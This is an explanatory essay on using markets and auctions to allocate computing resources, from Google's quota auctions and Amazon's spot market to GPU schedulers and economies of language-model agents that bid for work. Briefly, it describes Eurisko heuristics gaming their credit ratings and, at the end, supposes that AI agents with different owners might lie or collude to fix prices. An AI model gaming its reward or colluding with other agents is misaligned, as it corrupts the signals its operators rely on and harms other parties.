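Suppose a crowded cluster, X, has 10 processors for sale at a reserve price of 6 each, and a quiet one, Y, has 40 at a reserve price of 3 each. Team 1 wants 10 processors in either cluster and will pay up to 100. Teams 2 and 3 each want 10 in X, where their data are, and will pay up to 90 and 70. Team 1 buys 10 in Y for 30. Teams 2 and 3 both request the 10 in X, so the price there rises by the cap, say 0.5, in each round. At 7.5 the total is 75, so Team 3 drops out and Team 2 buys the processors. Team 3 can bid more next time or rewrite its software to run in Y.

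The method is fast because the work grows only in proportion to the number of teams and the number of resources. With about 100 of each, slow, unoptimised code took a few minutes. The resulting allocation fits the supply and the bids, but it may be far from the best one. For example, if two teams will each pay at most 1 for the last unit, both drop out when the price passes 1, and nobody gets it.

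The auction always ends if every team only buys or only sells, because each buyer has a price at which it gives up, but it may never end if teams offer swaps. Suppose one team will exchange 2 processors in cluster Y for 2 in cluster X and pay up to 2 extra, and another will exchange 1 in X for 1 in Y and pay up to 1 extra. At equal prices both want to trade, but X is one processor short, so its price rises. When X costs over 1 more than Y, the first team withdraws. Nobody is then left to supply the processor the second team wants in Y, so the price of Y rises until the first team returns, and the cycle repeats with both prices climbing forever. No prices would clear the market in this example, but Stokely and colleagues warn that the auction can fail even when such prices exist. They consider such cases contrived and suspect that a simple condition, such as traders buying more than they sell,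 would prevent them.

Google's first six auctions, held over several months, raised prices for resources that had been oversubscribed. Most bids were for space in underused clusters, and most offers to sell came from overused ones. Some large teams sold their space in expensive clusters and moved. Others paid a large premium to keep growing where they were, apparently because moving would have required too much engineering. Managers would have had to guess how hard moving would be for each team, but the teams had this knowledge and could act on it through the market, as Hayek argued of people on the spot.

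It is harder to tell how much the auction itself contributed. The reserve prices already made crowded clusters expensive and lightly used ones cheap, so a price list with the same weights might have led many of the same teams to move. Stokely and colleagues did not run that comparison, but they note that with few bidders the market becomes a set of fixed prices that differ by cluster.

Bids became more accurate with practice. In the last three auctions, half of the winning bids were within 0.92%, 0.25% and 0.09% of the final price. But the website showed provisional prices while bidding was open, so teams may have bid close to the final price just by checking them. The average gap was larger, at 6%, 21% and 2%, partly because some sellers asked for almost nothing and trusted competition to bring a fair price. Some early buyers also bid very little, hoping no one else would want the resources.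 Other teams learned to profit from price differences between successive auctions. Google responded with a stricter budgeting process to discourage hoarding.

Google still priced quota after the experiment, although its later description of the pricing does not include the auction. In a paper on Borg, Google's cluster manager, Verma and colleagues (2015) wrote that quota prices varied between data centres according to the company's capacity planning. High-priority quota cost more. Many teams still bought more than they needed to guard against future shortages, and Google compensated by overselling low-priority quota.

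### Obstacles to using markets

Google could decide what its market was for. Shneidman and colleagues, who listed the obstacles to computer markets in 2005, considered machines shared by several institutions, where no one had this authority. Users would have to agree on an explicit policy. They might want resources to go to whoever values them most, or to favour small experiments or under-represented groups. An auction serves the first aim, so it solves the wrong problem if the users don't share that aim. The US Congress faced this choice over radio frequencies. The government had given them out by lottery for years before Congress ordered regulators to use an efficient method.

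Another obstacle is that users must predict their needs when a market sells blocks of time minutes or days ahead. A program's use of memory and processor time can vary greatly with its input. If a user asks for too little, the program performs badly. If the user asks for too much without offering more money, the bid is less attractive and may lose. Resources also depend on each other. Memory, for example, is useless without some processor time, so the market has to either sell them together or let buyers end up with combinations that don't work.

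Buyers also need to know what the resources are worth to them. Shneidman and colleagues ask how much a researcher should value four hours of processor time when a conference deadline is a week away. Valuing every possible bundle of resources would be tedious, so they thought the bidding screen might affect whether people accepted a market more than anything else did.

Shneidman and colleagues also thought an internal currency makes these judgements less reliable. Users who care little about getting more time on the system have no reason to contribute machines for credits they can't spend elsewhere. Someone also has to manage the supply of credits, because such currencies are prone to shortages, hoarding and inflation. They suggested using real money instead. They expected researchers to dislike losing a machine to a richer group, but pointed out that research grants already have a similar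 effect.

### How Mirage's users gamed its auctions

Mirage, an auction system that ran at about the same time, tested several of these concerns. It allocated time on 148 wireless sensors in the ceiling of an Intel laboratory in Berkeley, and researchers across the United States could use the sensors for free. *Online Mechanism and Virtual Currency Design for Distributed Systems* (Ng, 2011) reports that in the system's first four months, from December 2004 to April 2005, 11 research projects received 312,148 sensor-hours, nearly three-quarters of the available time.

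A bid specified how many sensors the project wanted, for how long and within what period, and the most it would pay in credits. Every project started with 1,000 credits, or 2,000 for the laboratory's own staff. The system redistributed the credits that winners paid, so projects that stayed away at busy times could save for later. To limit hoarding, Mirage taxed savings at 5% every four hours, which would halve them in a little over two days without new income.

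The bids suggest that the projects could express how urgent their work was. Prices per sensor-hour varied by several orders of magnitude and rose exponentially before two conference deadlines, when the sensors were almost fully booked. A scheduler without prices would not have had this measure of urgency. But Mirage charged winners what they bid, so bidders had a reason to offer less than the sensor time was worth to them, and Ng found four strategies that exploited the design.

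- Bidding low when demand was low. All bids were public at first, so users could see when they had little competition. One user often bid 1 or 2 credits.

- Adjusting bids repeatedly. Most users bid once and logged off, while a few watched the auction and narrowly outbid them at the last minute. Mirage switched to sealed bids in March 2005 to stop this and the low bidding.

- Asking for shorter periods. Mirage sold time up to 72 hours ahead. When all of it was booked, only one new hour became available every hour. Someone who wanted 32 hours had to wait for 32 of them to accumulate, and a rival could take them earlier by bidding for 16 hours twice. Everyone then had a reason to ask for shorter and shorter periods. Mirage responded by extending the schedule to 104 hours while still requiring every booking to start within the first 72, so short bids no longer had an advantage.

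- Splitting a request into one high bid and several low ones. Mirage ranked bids by price per sensor-hour. On 2 April 2005 one user bid 1,590 credits for all 97 sensors of one type for 32 hours, or 0.51 per sensor-hour. Another bid 130 for 40 of the sensors for four hours, or 0.81 per sensor-hour, and won. The first bid then no longer fitted, since it needed all 97. The second user took the other 57 sensors with bids of 5 and 1, and so got all 97 for an average of 0.35.

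The last strategy worked even though the bids were sealed by then. Ng suggested limiting users to one bid at a time or charging a fee for each bid. The users were a fairly close-knit community, but when some began to game the auction, many others followed. This is evidence against relying on goodwill, as earlier computer centres had done with some success. The gaming does not show that first come, first served would have done better. Ng thought that even a flawed auction could greatly increase the total value of the work, though nobody ran the two methods side by side on the sensors.

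Ng later designed an auction called Roller, in which users do best by honestly reporting how much they value the resources and the size of their request. In simulations of virtual currencies, a policy that rewarded active bidding was among the better policies for getting resources to the users who valued them most.

Bellagio, a similar system that AuYoung and colleagues described in 2004, auctioned reservations on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of machines that universities and companies shared for research. But PlanetLab still mainly allocated machines without considering how much each user valued them. At busy times every user kept a share, but few got as much as they wanted.

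### Tycoon and continuous bids

Kevin Lai and colleagues at Hewlett-Packard blamed the slow adoption of markets partly on the effort of bidding, and designed *Tycoon* to reduce it. A user puts credits into an account on a machine and chooses how long they should last. Until the credits run out, the machine divides its processor time in proportion to each user's rate of spending. If one user assigns 90 credits to 1,000 seconds and another assigns 90 to 3,000 seconds, the first gets three-quarters of the processor and the second gets one-quarter. The second user can get a larger share just by shortening the period. Users who leave part of their share unused pay proportionately less and can spend the remaining credits later.

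The prototype ran on 22 machines in California and England. It could reallocate all of them in less than 30 seconds and typically slowed a program by less than 5%. Lai and colleagues estimated that the design could support 24 active users on 500 machines with modest equipment. Each machine ran its own auction, so if one failed, the others kept running. The prototype could sell only processor time, because the available software could not divide memory and disk space reliably.

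The system was easy to use, but users still had a reason to bid strategically. A user alone on a machine gets all of it for the smallest possible bid. With several users, bidding below the true value can also be better under Lai and colleagues' formula if credits have other uses, although they thought each user would do best to bid the true value. Suppose the whole machine is worth 40 credits a second to a user and the others bid 10 in total. Bidding 40 gets the user four-fifths of the machine, which is worth 32 but costs 40. Bidding 10 gets the user half the machine, which is worth 20 and costs 10.

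### Amazon's spot market

In December 2009, Amazon opened a much larger market that used real money. Customers of its cloud service could bid for spare servers, which it called spot instances. Irwin, Shenoy and colleagues describe it in *The Price is (Not) Right* as the first large public market of this kind after decades of research. Customers could usually rent a server for 50% to 90% less than the regular "on-demand" price, but Amazon could take it back at any time.

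Suppose Amazon has three spare servers and four customers bid 10, 8, 6 and 4 cents an hour. The three highest bidders each get a server, and all pay the lowest winning bid, 6 cents. If a new customer bids 9 cents, the price rises to 8 and the customer who bid 6 loses the server. If Amazon then needs one of the servers for an on-demand customer, the price rises to 9 and the customer who bid 8 also loses theirs. Amazon had a separate market for each type of server in each location, so there were thousands of markets.

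Amazon never published the exact rule for setting spot prices. Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues (2013), in *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing*, tried to work it out from 64 price histories, mostly from the first half of 2010. For each possible bid, they calculated the proportion of time it would have kept a server running. This proportion rose in a straight line as the bid increased, often to above 95%, and then levelled off. With prices measured relative to the on-demand price, the lines had the same shape across regions and server types. Bids from thousands of independent customers would be unlikely to produce such a pattern. Spot prices also showed no weekly cycle, although demand in three other clouds did.

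The researchers concluded that most prices came from a hidden reserve price, which moved at random within a narrow band. They could imitate its movements with a formula in which each price change was −0.7 times the previous one plus a random amount. On average, prices were above the band only 2% of the time, and the researchers thought that bids hardly ever set the price in the other 98%. They suspected that Amazon usually had more spare servers than customers wanted. When there are enough servers for everyone who bids above the reserve, the price stays at the reserve. An outside analysis can't prove how Amazon set its prices, but a reserve price would explain the pattern without assuming that Amazon broke its own rules.

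When servers were scarce, prices could rise sharply. Irwin and colleagues report prices above $1,000 an hour for servers that normally cost $0.10. Some customers had made extremely high bids to avoid losing their servers, assuming they would never have to pay that much. When enough customers did this, their bids set the price. Amazon then limited bids to between four and ten times the on-demand price.

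In November 2017 Amazon stopped requiring bids and announced that prices would "adjust more gradually, based on longer-term trends in supply and demand". Customers may still set a maximum price, which by default equals the on-demand price. After the change, prices barely moved for months at a time. But Amazon can now take back a server even when the price is below the customer's maximum, so customers can no longer protect themselves by setting a higher one. *Amazon's spotty pricing*, a retrospective in the trade publication DCD, treats the change as the end of the market.

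Amazon did not explain the decision in detail, but Irwin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Companies with fixed budgets disliked changing prices, and few customers had the skill to choose among thousands of markets. Bidding also caused extra interruptions, because one customer could displace another even when Amazon's supply of spare servers had not shrunk. Each interruption could destroy work, which made the servers less valuable to everyone. Google and Microsoft sold their spare servers at fixed prices.

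The on-demand price also made bids less informative. Suppose an on-demand server costs 10 cents an hour and a customer can switch to one whenever the spot price passes 10. That customer can bid 10 whether the job is worth 11 cents an hour or 100. As more customers learned this, Amazon could learn less from the bids about how much each job was worth, and spot prices would approach 10. Some researchers had also written software that kept moving jobs to the cheapest server. If everyone used it, the cheapest server would soon become expensive, much as in Huberman and Hogg's model of programs that all choose the same resource.

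The new system gives customers less information. The old price history showed how often a customer making a given bid would have lost the server, which could help a company decide, for example, how often a long computation should save its progress. Customers could also check that Amazon was following its own rule. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025) mentions evidence that prices were higher after the change, with some exceptions, and infers that Amazon wanted more profit. Analysis by Irwin and colleagues suggests that a simpler product could also attract more customers, so higher revenue need not have come only from higher prices.

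*The Rise of RaaS*, written while Amazon still took bids, predicted that by about 2020 clouds would sell processor time, memory and network capacity separately to software agents acting for customers, at prices that might change every few seconds. Billing did become finer, and Amazon began charging by the second in 2017. But that year Amazon also made its spot prices less responsive to demand, and continuous trading between customers' agents did not become the normal way to buy computing.

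### Fair shares of GPUs

Machine-learning clusters are harder to allocate. Their most valuable machines contain graphics processors (GPUs), which do the calculations for training neural networks. A training job often needs many GPUs at once for hours or days, and it runs faster when they are close together. Many schedulers for these clusters use fairness rules, and some use the mathematics of markets without any money.

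Dominant resource fairness (DRF), which Ali Ghodsi and colleagues proposed in 2011, is a leading rule for sharing clusters with several types of resource without prices. A user's dominant resource is the one they use the largest fraction of, and DRF equalizes this fraction across users where it can. Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of user B's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. A's dominant resource is memory and B's is processors. DRF lets A run 3 tasks, which use 12 of the 18 gigabytes, and B run 2 tasks, which use 6 of the 9 processors. Each user then has two-thirds of their dominant resource, and no processors are left.

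The market alternative gives each user the same budget and finds the prices at which everything sells. It allows more tasks in total, but B can gain by claiming that each task needs 2 gigabytes instead of 1. Task counts in the table can be fractional.

| Method | A's tasks | B's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the cluster each | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| DRF | 3 | 2 |
| DRF, B exaggerates | 3 | 2 |
| Market with equal budgets | 4.09 | 1.64 |
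| Market with equal budgets, B exaggerates | 3.6 | 1.8 |

B's false claim makes memory look scarcer, which raises the price of memory and lowers the price of processors. B mostly buys processors, so it gains at A's expense. Under DRF, the claim changes nothing because B's dominant resource is still processors. Ghodsi and colleagues proved that no user can gain by misstating their needs under DRF. In a market with hundreds of users, one false claim would hardly affect prices, so this advantage of DRF matters most in small clusters. Neither method, in this form, gives priority to more important work.

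GPU clusters often contain several generations of chips, and newer chips speed up some jobs much more than others. Gandiva-fair, a scheduler that Chaudhary and colleagues at Microsoft Research presented in 2020, lets users gain from this difference by trading GPUs. Suppose two users each have four old GPUs and four new ones. The new chips run the first user's jobs 1.25 times as fast as the old ones and the second user's jobs 5 times as fast. If the first user trades one new GPU for two of the second user's old ones, the first user gains 2 − 1.25 = 0.75 old GPUs' worth of work and the second gains 5 − 2 = 3. The scheduler measures the speeds and arranges the trades itself, and it divides GPU time with a version of stride scheduling. Chaudhary and colleagues tested it on a cluster of 200 GPUs.

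*Themis* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) uses an auction to allocate GPUs. For each application, it divides the expected finishing time in the shared cluster by the time the work would take on an equal, private share of the cluster. An application that would need 10 hours on its own share but will take 15 in the shared cluster has a ratio of 1.5, which means sharing has made it worse off. When GPUs become free, the scheduler offers them to the applications with the highest ratios, and each bids by reporting the ratio it would have under different allocations. The auctioneer chooses the allocation that maximises the product of their benefits.

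To discourage exaggeration, the auctioneer withholds part of each winner's allocation. If an application's presence reduces the product of the others' benefits to 80% of what it would have been, the application gets 80% of its allocation. The withheld GPUs take the place of a payment in money, and the scheduler gives them to other applications. In tests based on records from a real cluster, Themis was more than 2.25 times as fair as competing schedulers by its own measure, and 5% to 250% more efficient.

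Training jobs can also change speed as they run, for example when they start processing more data at each step. *Shockwave* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) plans for such changes with a market model in which the value of a GPU to each job varies over time. A central program solves the model, so the jobs never bid. Zheng and colleagues reported that Shockwave finished sets of jobs about 1.3 times as fast as existing fair schedulers and was about twice as fair.

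These schedulers use market theory to define a good allocation, and Themis also uses it to discourage false reports. They avoid the currency problems that Shneidman and colleagues described because users have no credits to hoard. But users also can't save up for an important week, as Mirage's users could before a conference. Whoever runs the cluster decides how much each user's work should count.

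### Inside AI laboratories

There are few first-hand accounts of how AI companies divide their computing power, and those from OpenAI describe decisions by managers. In July 2023 the company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a 2025 interview that senior executives decide how to split computing power between research and products, and that the heads of research divide the research share.

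A market with budgets would have made a shortage easier to identify, because the safety team's budget and the price of GPUs would have shown whether the team had received less than promised or wanted more than its share could buy. The team could also have saved unused credits for a large experiment. But the market would not have settled how much the team deserved, since somebody would still have had to decide its income, and the company's leaders could have cut that income as long as they issued the currency.

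## AI agents that pay each other for work

When a system made of many small programs succeeds after twenty steps in a row, it can be hard to tell which steps helped and which made no difference. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. One solution is to let programs buy unfinished work from each other, because the price a program gets for its work is an estimate of what it contributed.

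### Paying the previous step

John Holland proposed a method of this kind in 1985 and called it the bucket brigade, after the line of people who pass buckets of water towards a fire. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a series of first-price auctions. Programs bid for the right to take the next step, and the winner pays its bid to the program that took the previous one. A program that often completes the task can afford to bid more. Its higher bids raise the income of the program that acts just before it, which can then bid more too. Over many attempts, the reward for success spreads back to the early steps, although no part of the system traces the whole chain.

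Eurisko, a learning program that Miller and Drexler discussed in 1988, assigned credit to its heuristics, or rules of thumb, without having them pay each other. Its author, Douglas Lenat, gave it many heuristics for exploring subjects such as set theory and chip design. Some made new heuristics by altering old ones. Some rated others for "interestingness", a number that decided how much processor time each heuristic got. One heuristic claimed credit for others' work just by listing itself as a creator of highly rated heuristics. Lenat also reported that Eurisko consistently got into endless loops in long runs.

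Lenat limited the damage partly by moving certain rating heuristics to a protected level that the others could not alter. Miller and Drexler objected that this works only if every heuristic that gives ratings is on that level, and then a large part of the system can never improve. Banning heuristics from rating themselves would not be enough either. If heuristic J regularly gives heuristic K a high rating, K benefits when J becomes more influential, so a version of K that passes some of its resources to J will do better than one that does not, and both will grow without rating themselves.

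They thought the problem was that a heuristic could create a claim on processor time just by giving a rating. They proposed that heuristics trade like the objects in an agoric system, with a heuristic's creators holding shares in it and dividing its royalties. J and K would then run out of money unless others wanted what they produced, just as a loop of unused objects does when it cannot pay its rent.

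### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum built a working economy of this kind in the 1990s and named it the Hayek machine. Baum, in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, described an early version in 1996. The "idiots" are simple agents. Each has a condition that says when it may act, an action, a bid and some money. The machine works in five steps:

1. Every agent whose condition fits the current state of the problem enters its bid.

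2. The highest bidder takes its action, which changes the state.

3. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first agent in an attempt pays the system.

4. If the action completes the task, the agent collects the reward. Otherwise it receives the next agent's bid.

5. Rich agents create new agents, and the system removes agents that run out of money.

Suppose a task needs three actions in order, which agents A, B and C can perform, and the reward is 10. A bids 3, B bids 5 and C bids 8.

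| Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 to the system | 5 from B | 2 |
| B | 5 to A | 8 from C | 3 |
| C | 8 to B | 10 as the reward | 2 |

The system keeps 3 of the reward of 10, and the agents gain the other 7. If a new agent, D, bids 6, takes B's turn and spoils the work so that no one can continue, D pays A 6 and receives nothing. If D started with 10, a second such failure leaves it with −2, and the system removes it. A rightly loses nothing through D's mistakes, because it did its own part properly.

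Competition also raises the bids. If an agent that does B's job equally well enters with a bid of 6, it takes B's place and still gains 2, while A earns 6 instead of 5. Further newcomers push the price close to 8, the amount the next agent will pay. Baum lists three effects. The price becomes an estimate of the future reward from using an agent, the agent with the highest estimate acts next, and a newcomer can establish itself only if it is worth more than its direct competitors.

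*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version based on two principles, conservation of money and property rights.

Conservation of money means that whatever one agent receives, another agent or the source of the reward has paid. Suppose the system credited sellers without charging buyers. If agent X kept putting a block on a stack and agent Y kept taking it off, each bidding 5 for its turn, each would earn 5 whenever the other bought a turn, without making any progress. If buyers pay, X and Y gain nothing from each other.

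Under property rights, the winner of an auction owns the current state of the problem and receives whatever the next agent pays for it. If the system instead divided the reward equally among all the agents that had acted, an agent Z that took a turn and did nothing would get a quarter of the 10, reducing the shares of A, B and C. An agent that did damage which the others later repaired would also get a share. With ownership, Z has to outbid B, perhaps by paying 5.1, and can then sell the unchanged state for only 5. An agent that does damage loses even more, because the state it sells is worth less than the one it bought.

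Baum tested the machine on Blocks World, a simulation in which agents move blocks one at a time to copy a given stack. The blocks they need may lie under others, so they have to plan ahead. In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, Baum (1999) reported that the machine learned to solve such problems of any size efficiently when it was given some simple features of the problem and rewarded for partial progress. Baum and Durdanovic report that the later version, which started from random computer code, learned to solve almost all random problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods could handle stacks of at most 8 blocks. It also learned to unscramble about half of a randomly scrambled Rubik's cube.

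These results are good evidence that a system can learn long sequences of useful steps through payments. But Blocks World suits the method unusually well, because one agent acts at a time and the program can easily check whether the stacks match.

### Second-price auctions and copies

Chang and colleagues wrote that nobody had proved that such bidding leads a group of agents to the best behaviour it is capable of, and they proved this for a version with second-price auctions. Agents bid for the current state of the problem, and the winner changes it and sells the result at the next auction. If every agent bids the total reward that would follow from it acting now and the best agents acting afterwards, the highest bidder is always the right agent to act. A second-price auction gives agents a reason to bid this amount, but only if later agents do the same, because an agent's earnings depend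 on the later agents' bids.

However, second-price auctions break Baum's rule about money, because in this version the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest. If C bids 8 for B's work and a rival bids 5, B receives 8, C pays 5 and the remaining 3 is new money. C could bid 100 and still pay 5, and B's work would then appear to be worth 100. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

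Agents can also settle on bids that let the wrong one win. Suppose a turn is worth 1 to the first agent and 2 to the second, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays the second's bid, which is 0. The second would have to pay 100 to win a turn worth 2 to it. Neither can gain by changing its bid, so the agent that values the turn less keeps acting.

The solution was to include at least two copies of every agent. Copies value each state equally, so the two highest bids are the same, and the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. Competition between the copies also pushes them to bid accurately while they learn.

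Chang and colleagues tested this in a row of six positions with a reward of 0.8 at the right-hand end. Without copies of the agents, no version found the best route. When sellers received only what buyers paid, bids fell almost to zero, because a buyer without a close rival had no reason to offer much. When the system made up the difference, the agent that moved left outbid the one that moved right. The version that learned fastest used copies and paid sellers the second-highest bid.

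In another test, a simulated robot had to open a door and reach a green goal. When the reward moved to a blue goal, the market adapted much faster than a single neural network that chose among the same skills. In a third test, agents rotated and shifted images of handwritten digits until a separate program could recognise them. They succeeded about 93% of the time on average. The problems were tiny, but the tests showed that the proof could guide a working system.

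### The Hayek machine with language models

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models. All the agents use the same model, but each has its own prompts specifying when to act and what to do. Agents pay rent between tasks, and the system removes any whose wealth falls below zero. Successful agents write slightly altered versions of their own prompts for new agents, and bankrupt ones write amended prompts meant to correct their failures.

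The system sets an agent's bid the first time the agent is eligible to act, placing it slightly above the highest competing bid. The bid never changes after that. A new agent therefore wins its first auction and gets a trial, after which it survives only if it earns enough.

One test used MATH, a set of competition math problems. Each agent worked as a planner, an executor or a verifier and wrote only about 128 tokens at a time. In the best run with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the agents' accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for a single agent that could write a full solution. The average across runs was 43.9%, which is lower than the single agent's accuracy.

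The results were better on questions about company finances, where each agent in the economy could use only one of four tools, while the single agent could use all four. Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the economy to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Average score | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with all the tools | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
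| No altered copies of successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No replacements based on failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered the score by 4.5 points, and removing either way of creating new agents lowered it by about 19 to 26 points. Most of the improvement seems to have come from using wealth to decide which prompts to keep and rewrite, and much less from bidding for turns.

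On a chip-design task, the economy's designs averaged 39.3 on a combined measure of energy and delay (lower is better), compared with 43.1 for a single agent using the same model. In another run on the finance questions, Qi and colleagues added an agent with all the tools. That type multiplied briefly and then fell back to one agent, while each type of specialist grew to between five and eight agents. They think the specialists developed sharper rules about when to act.

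After training, Qi and colleagues stopped all payments and froze the population. The agent with the highest bid still acted. The payments were no longer needed because they had already shown which agents were useful.

### Agents that set their own bids

An outside company would set its own agent's bids and try to make a profit. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied such agents in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026). They point out that Chang's copies would drive these companies away. If an agent's copy bids the same amount, the winner pays the full value of its turn and earns nothing. No owner would add a copy that destroys its own profit, and owners would also try to stop competitors from copying their agents. A company that owned all the agents could make the copies itself, since it would not mind if individual agents earned nothing.

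Having only one buyer is worse. Gemp and colleagues simulated a network of translators with a reward of $1 for each finished translation. Translating from French to English directly cost $0.50, but going through Spanish cost $0.02. With one agent on each link, a buyer often had no serious rival and offered almost nothing. In the three-agent example, C might offer B 1 instead of 8, and B would lose 4 on work it had bought for 5. The translators who had sold their work too cheaply went bankrupt. Their exit left other buyers without rivals, and the bankruptcies spread until the whole network failed. An ordinary second-price auction avoided this only because the platform paid a subsidy of up to $0.88 on a single sale.

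The market found the cheap routes when each link had two agents with slightly different costs, although two of the four bidding methods still performed poorly. All four methods worked when each link had four agents.

In the main experiments, the winner paid its own bid. Each agent paired a language model with a small neural network that learned how to bid. The network estimated what the next agent would pay, subtracted the cost of running the model, and bid a fraction of the result. If an agent expects to sell for 9 and its costs are 1, its turn is worth 8. If it bids three-quarters of this and wins, it pays 6 and gains 2. In the most successful method, called mirror descent, the agent lowered the fraction after a win and raised it after a loss.

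One test was a market for research on news questions. Two competing agents searched each of four document collections, and another agent wrote the final answer. The test compared this market with a single agent that planned its own searches and could take the same number of steps. Every agent in the market used the smaller model.

| Method | Success rate | Cost per task (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, smaller model | 48.4% | 0.035 |
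| Single agent, larger model | 78.8% | 1.060 |
| Market, mirror descent | 73.4% | 0.102 |
| Market, general-purpose learning method | 40.0% | 0.053 |

With good bidding, the market came close to the larger model's performance at a tenth of the cost. When the agents learned to bid with PPO, a general-purpose method, the market did worse than a single small agent. As competition grew, profits fell below their earlier average, so PPO treated even winning bids as mistakes and the agents learned to bid too low.

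At every step, a central language model also scored each agent's relevance to the task, and the agents based their bids on these scores. This assessor accounted for almost half of the market's cost in the news test. In a test that required combining facts from several paragraphs, the market answered 85.0% of questions correctly and a single small agent 84.8%. The market's agents cost 0.019 cents per task, but the assessor raised the total to 0.344 cents, about eight times the cost of the single agent. An orchestrator could have used the same scores to assign the work directly, but Gemp and colleagues do not report how the market compares with that approach in either test.

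One experiment compared a market of agents with an orchestrator on Olympiad-level mathematics. Agents bid to propose, check or improve a solution, and one agent bid to submit it. Work stopped when the submitter outbid the others. The market solved 74.8% of the problems with an average of 0.28 improvements per problem. The orchestrator, a model instructed to decide when to continue, solved 72.6% with an average of 0.24. Making two improvements on every problem gave 71.8%. The market's advantage over the orchestrator is statistically significant, but the market's bidding network had been trained on similar problems, while the orchestrator worked from a prompt.

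The design also allows only one agent to own a task at a time, so agents cannot work on separate parts in parallel. *Markets, Not Planners* (2026) describes a related design in which contractors bid for tasks and subcontract parts of them, but Gemp and colleagues note that a single model estimates the value of the work.

### How well models judge their own work

Gemp and colleagues trained separate bidding networks because language models are poor judges of their own costs and chances of success. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) measured this in *MarketBench*. They gave six models 93 bugs from real software projects and asked them, before they started, how likely they were to fix each bug in one attempt and how many tokens they would use.

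They then simulated an auction for each job. Each job offered a random payment of up to $1, and a failure cost the model $2. A model's break-even price was its estimated running cost plus the expected penalty, divided by its stated chance of success, and it took the job if the payment was higher.

Suppose a job costs $0.10 to run, the penalty for failure is $2, and the true chance of success is 80%. The expected penalty is $0.40, so the break-even price is 0.50/0.80, or about $0.63. A model that estimates its chance of success at 90% calculates a break-even price of $0.33, so it accepts jobs priced between $0.33 and $0.63, on which it loses money on average. An equally capable model that estimates 60% calculates $1.50 and rejects profitable jobs priced below that.

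| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 fixed the same proportion of bugs, but Gemini won about sixteen times as many auctions. GPT-5.2 earned $0.006 per task but would have earned $0.385 if it had known exactly which bugs it could fix. Only the two Claude models predicted their success on each task more accurately than they would have by giving their average success rate every time. The models' estimates of token use were even worse. Gemini estimated that it would use about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000.

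Telling each model its record on the other tasks reduced the typical gap between its stated and actual chances of success from about 11 percentage points to 6. But average profit hardly changed, falling from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. The models judged their general ability better but still could not tell which bugs they could fix.

Fradkin and Krishnan also used bids to assign 50 of the tasks among the six models, with a second model trying if the first failed. The models fixed 29 bugs this way, while GPT-5.2 alone, with two attempts, fixed 24. In a second run of the market under matching conditions, the models fixed 23. They fixed 27 when a central router, a single call to GPT-5.2-pro, assigned the workers, and 28 in a market where bidders knew their own records. Since two runs of the same market differed by six bugs, these comparisons can't show which method is better. Fradkin and Krishnan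 think the gain over a single model came mostly from having several different models available.

Better tools made a bigger difference than any method of assigning tasks. GPT-5.2 fixed 37 of the same 50 bugs when it could run commands and tests and revise its work. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at judging their own abilities, a skill that a market would need from them.

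Several designs avoid relying on a model's own estimate. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) corrects each model's stated confidence for its known tendency to be too high or too low before auctioning a reasoning step. Its reported results are at least comparable to those of single models and central routers on five main benchmarks. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), each agent bids with a short written plan. The system estimates the cost from the plan's length and the model's price per token, and a jury of all the agents, including the plan's author, judges the plan's value. Fradkin and Krishnan don't count this as a true market because the agents don't set prices for their own work.

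In *IEMAS* (2026), a platform predicts each agent's cost, speed and quality, then matches requests to agents in an auction where both sides submit prices. The platform also considers how much of the same text an agent has already processed, since this overlap makes the work cheaper. In *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025), agents have a fixed budget in each round and bid to send messages to the others, and a trained network estimates how much each message would help the team. Both systems collect much of the information centrally before bidding starts, which makes them closer to a planner than to Baum's economy.

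Bidding also uses computing power. *COALESCE* (2025) warns that Contract Net, a bidding protocol from 1980, can overload large networks with messages. In Fradkin and Krishnan's first comparison, several models read each task before any started on it, and the market used 5.8 million tokens, compared with 4.4 million for GPT-5.2 alone. The market also fixed more bugs, so its cost per bug was only about 10% higher.

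### Collusion and manipulation

Fradkin and Krishnan's models had no incentive to lie, because they gave their estimates before the simulated auctions. Agents with different owners might have an incentive to lie or fix prices. Gemp and colleagues left collusion for later work, but their translation network suggests that if two rival buyers agreed to offer almost nothing, they would act like a single buyer and the agents selling to them would go bankrupt.

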